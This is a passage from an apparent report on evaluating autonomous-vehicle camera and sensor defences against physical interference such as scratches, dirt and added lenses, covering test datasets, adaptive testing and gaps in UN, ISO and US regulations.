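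The severity settings aren't comparable between disturbances. Dirt at its middle setting changes the picture far more than water at its strongest, and the first two water settings are almost the same. If a tester reports only that a detector copes with "level two", readers therefore learn little about how much interference it can handle.

The dataset also comes with scripts that disturb the other sensors. They can switch off one of the five radars, add errors to radar positions, remove up to 99% of radar or LiDAR points, or blank out part of the LiDAR's view. Testers can easily disturb several sensors at once with these scripts. Object labels and calibration stay the same, so they can compare clean and disturbed versions of the same moment.

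Kumar and colleagues tested one model on each of three tasks. Under disturbance, scores fell from 47.4 to 34.3 for outlining vehicles, from 70.9 to 60.1 for mapping the road and from 56.6 to 48.6 for detecting objects. They report only one disturbed score per model and don't break it down by type or severity of disturbance, so it's unclear which kind of dirt lowered the scores.

Kumar and colleagues judged the realism of the pictures by eye, and acknowledge that synthetic disturbances only approximate real ones. The scratches are the least realistic for testing a defence against attacks. Each disturbed pixel is

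I′ = (1 − α) × I + α × S,

where I is the original pixel, S is the scratch image and α is its opacity at that point. Nothing in this formula depends on where the lamps are. A synthetic scratch is a thin line that stays visible in any light, whereas a real one is far out of focus and may do almost nothing until a headlamp turns it into a streak. A detector trained on the synthetic kind might learn to find lines that a real camera never records.

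Synthetic dirt also doesn't affect the camera's exposure control, because the software adds it to finished pictures. The dirt doesn't dry or spread, and washing can't remove it. The software places many of the patterns at random, so before testing a detector that looks for stationary marks, a tester would have to make sure that each pattern keeps its position from frame to frame. Occluded nuScenes is good for finding weak software early, but the final evidence has to come from tests with real covers.

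### What the reviews found missing

Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies, published from 2019 to 2025, of attacks on road vehicles' perception. Only 15 included real-world tests, and fewer still covered varied weather and light. None examined performance that deteriorates gradually. Sixteen proposed defences that involve sensor fusion, often without evidence that the fusion software could handle the attack.

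Part of the reason is cost, since track tests need a closed site, a safety driver and a car fitted with instruments. Simulators can't yet replace these tests. Khan and colleagues point out that simulators were built to test ordinary driving, so they lack realistic models of effects such as a laser saturating a sensor. Few research groups also combine expertise in optics, machine learning and car engineering.

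Khan and colleagues recommend track tests or hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which the real camera and computer run in a laboratory while a simulator supplies the rest of the car and the road. For a camera defence, testers should put a real cover and a real lamp in front of the lens, because feeding altered pictures straight into the computer would bypass the optics, where the attack happens.

The review by Zhang, Luo and colleagues adds that researchers often test a simplified chain of software that behaves differently from a complete driving system. Apollo, for instance, smooths the paths of nearby objects before predicting where they will go, and may make no prediction for an object that is hardly moving. One published attack relies on a small error in a parked car's position growing into a large error in its predicted path, but Apollo wouldn't make that prediction.

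A complete system can also make an error worse. In a trial on nuScenes recordings, Zhang, Luo and colleagues switched a nearby car's label back and forth between "car" and "motorcycle". After half a second, the tracking software discarded the car's history, and the next stage stopped predicting the car's path. A test of the object detector alone would have recorded only a wrong label.

This is why the last step of the procedure measures the vehicle's behaviour. Useful measurements include the smallest gap to an obstacle, the hardest braking, the time from disturbance to response and the place where the vehicle stops. Comparing runs with the defence on and off shows whether it helps. A defence that prevents two collisions in 100 runs but causes ten emergency stops in traffic may not be worth having. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that some errors, such as a misread sign, cause harm only in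 particular situations, so the choice of test scenario also matters.

Their analysis leaves out systems in which a single neural network turns pictures directly into driving commands. Such a system may have no separate object list or tracker to examine, so testing the whole vehicle is even more important.

### Testers who know the defence

A detection rate measured against attackers who ignore the defence can be worthless. Suppose a check raises an alarm when two distance estimates differ by more than 3 metres. It detects every attack that shifts the distance by 10 metres, but a tester who knows the limit can shift it by 2.9 metres and never be detected. It is more useful to report that the check limits an undetected error to 3 metres, which may be adequate for an object 60 metres away but not for one 10 metres away.

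Testers should therefore know the software, the thresholds and the timing, and have time to try again after each failure. If the developers improve the defence, the testers need to design new attacks against the new version. When He and colleagues did this with a retrained depth model, their redesigned scratches still worked.

The report should also state how many attempts the testers made. In their main tests, He and colleagues allowed 100 trial evaluations for each scratch attack. A defence that survives 100 attempts might fail on the thousandth, so the result is evidence of strength only against attackers who make a similar number of attempts. Testing on hardware limits the number further, because each attempt may require a new cover. A practical compromise is to search in simulation and build only the best few designs.

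### What regulations and standards require

None of the main vehicle rules appears to require a test against deliberate optical interference. UN Regulation 155, which covers cybersecurity, comes closest. In countries that apply it, manufacturers must get each vehicle type approved before selling it. The text published by EUR-Lex (2025) requires the manufacturer to carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment", reduce the risks it finds and perform "appropriate and sufficient testing" of its security measures. The manufacturer chooses the tests and describes them and their results to the approval authority.

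The regulation's list of threats includes "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", but under a heading about vehicle connectivity. The matching countermeasure is security controls on systems with remote access, which do not address a scratched lens. Another entry covers manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. A scratch that causes a false distance reading would arguably fit this entry, though the drafters seem to have had other kinds of tampering in mind.

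The regulation's suggested countermeasures for manipulated sensor data include comparing data from different sources, but this is listed alongside threats such as a falsified mileage reading. If a listed countermeasure is unsuitable or insufficient, the manufacturer must find another. An approval authority could therefore ask how a car performs under interference from a laser or an added lens. But the regulation sets no optical test, so two manufacturers could win approval after very different amounts of testing.

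UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car in certain conditions without constant supervision. According to the copy on MarkLines, such a system must manage all situations, including failures, hand control back to the driver safely, and be able to stop if the driver doesn't respond. Law Insider's *Sensing requirements* specifies that the manufacturer must demonstrate the sensors' performance to an official testing body through a safety assessment and set tests. The regulation also covers wear, ageing, and conditions that shorten the sensors' range, such as fog. These provisions are relevant to a blocked or worn camera, whatever the cause, but they aren't a test against an attacker.

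A proposed amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2024) is more explicit about radio interference. It states that magnetic or electrical fields must not impair the lane-keeping system, and refers to UN Regulation 10 for the technical requirements. Regulation 10 covers electromagnetic compatibility, which, as noted earlier, is not enough to rule out deliberate interference.

Gao reaches a similar conclusion about both UN regulations in *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. Gao also finds too little detail on attacks against perception in ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity engineering standard, and in the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles.

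ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera facing low sun. Its methods suit tests of glare, rain and dirt. However, it excludes cybersecurity threats, so a manufacturer could follow it without testing against deliberate attacks.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, with no approval stage like the UN's. None of those standards appears to test a camera against deliberate interference. The standard for automatic emergency braking, as NHTSA issued it in 2024, does require cars to detect malfunctions caused by a blocked sensor and warn the driver. That should cover mud or a sticker that stops the system from working, but a scratch or an added lens may make the system misjudge distance without blocking the sensor. NHTSA can also investigate defects after vehicles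 are on the road, as it is doing with Tesla's camera warnings.
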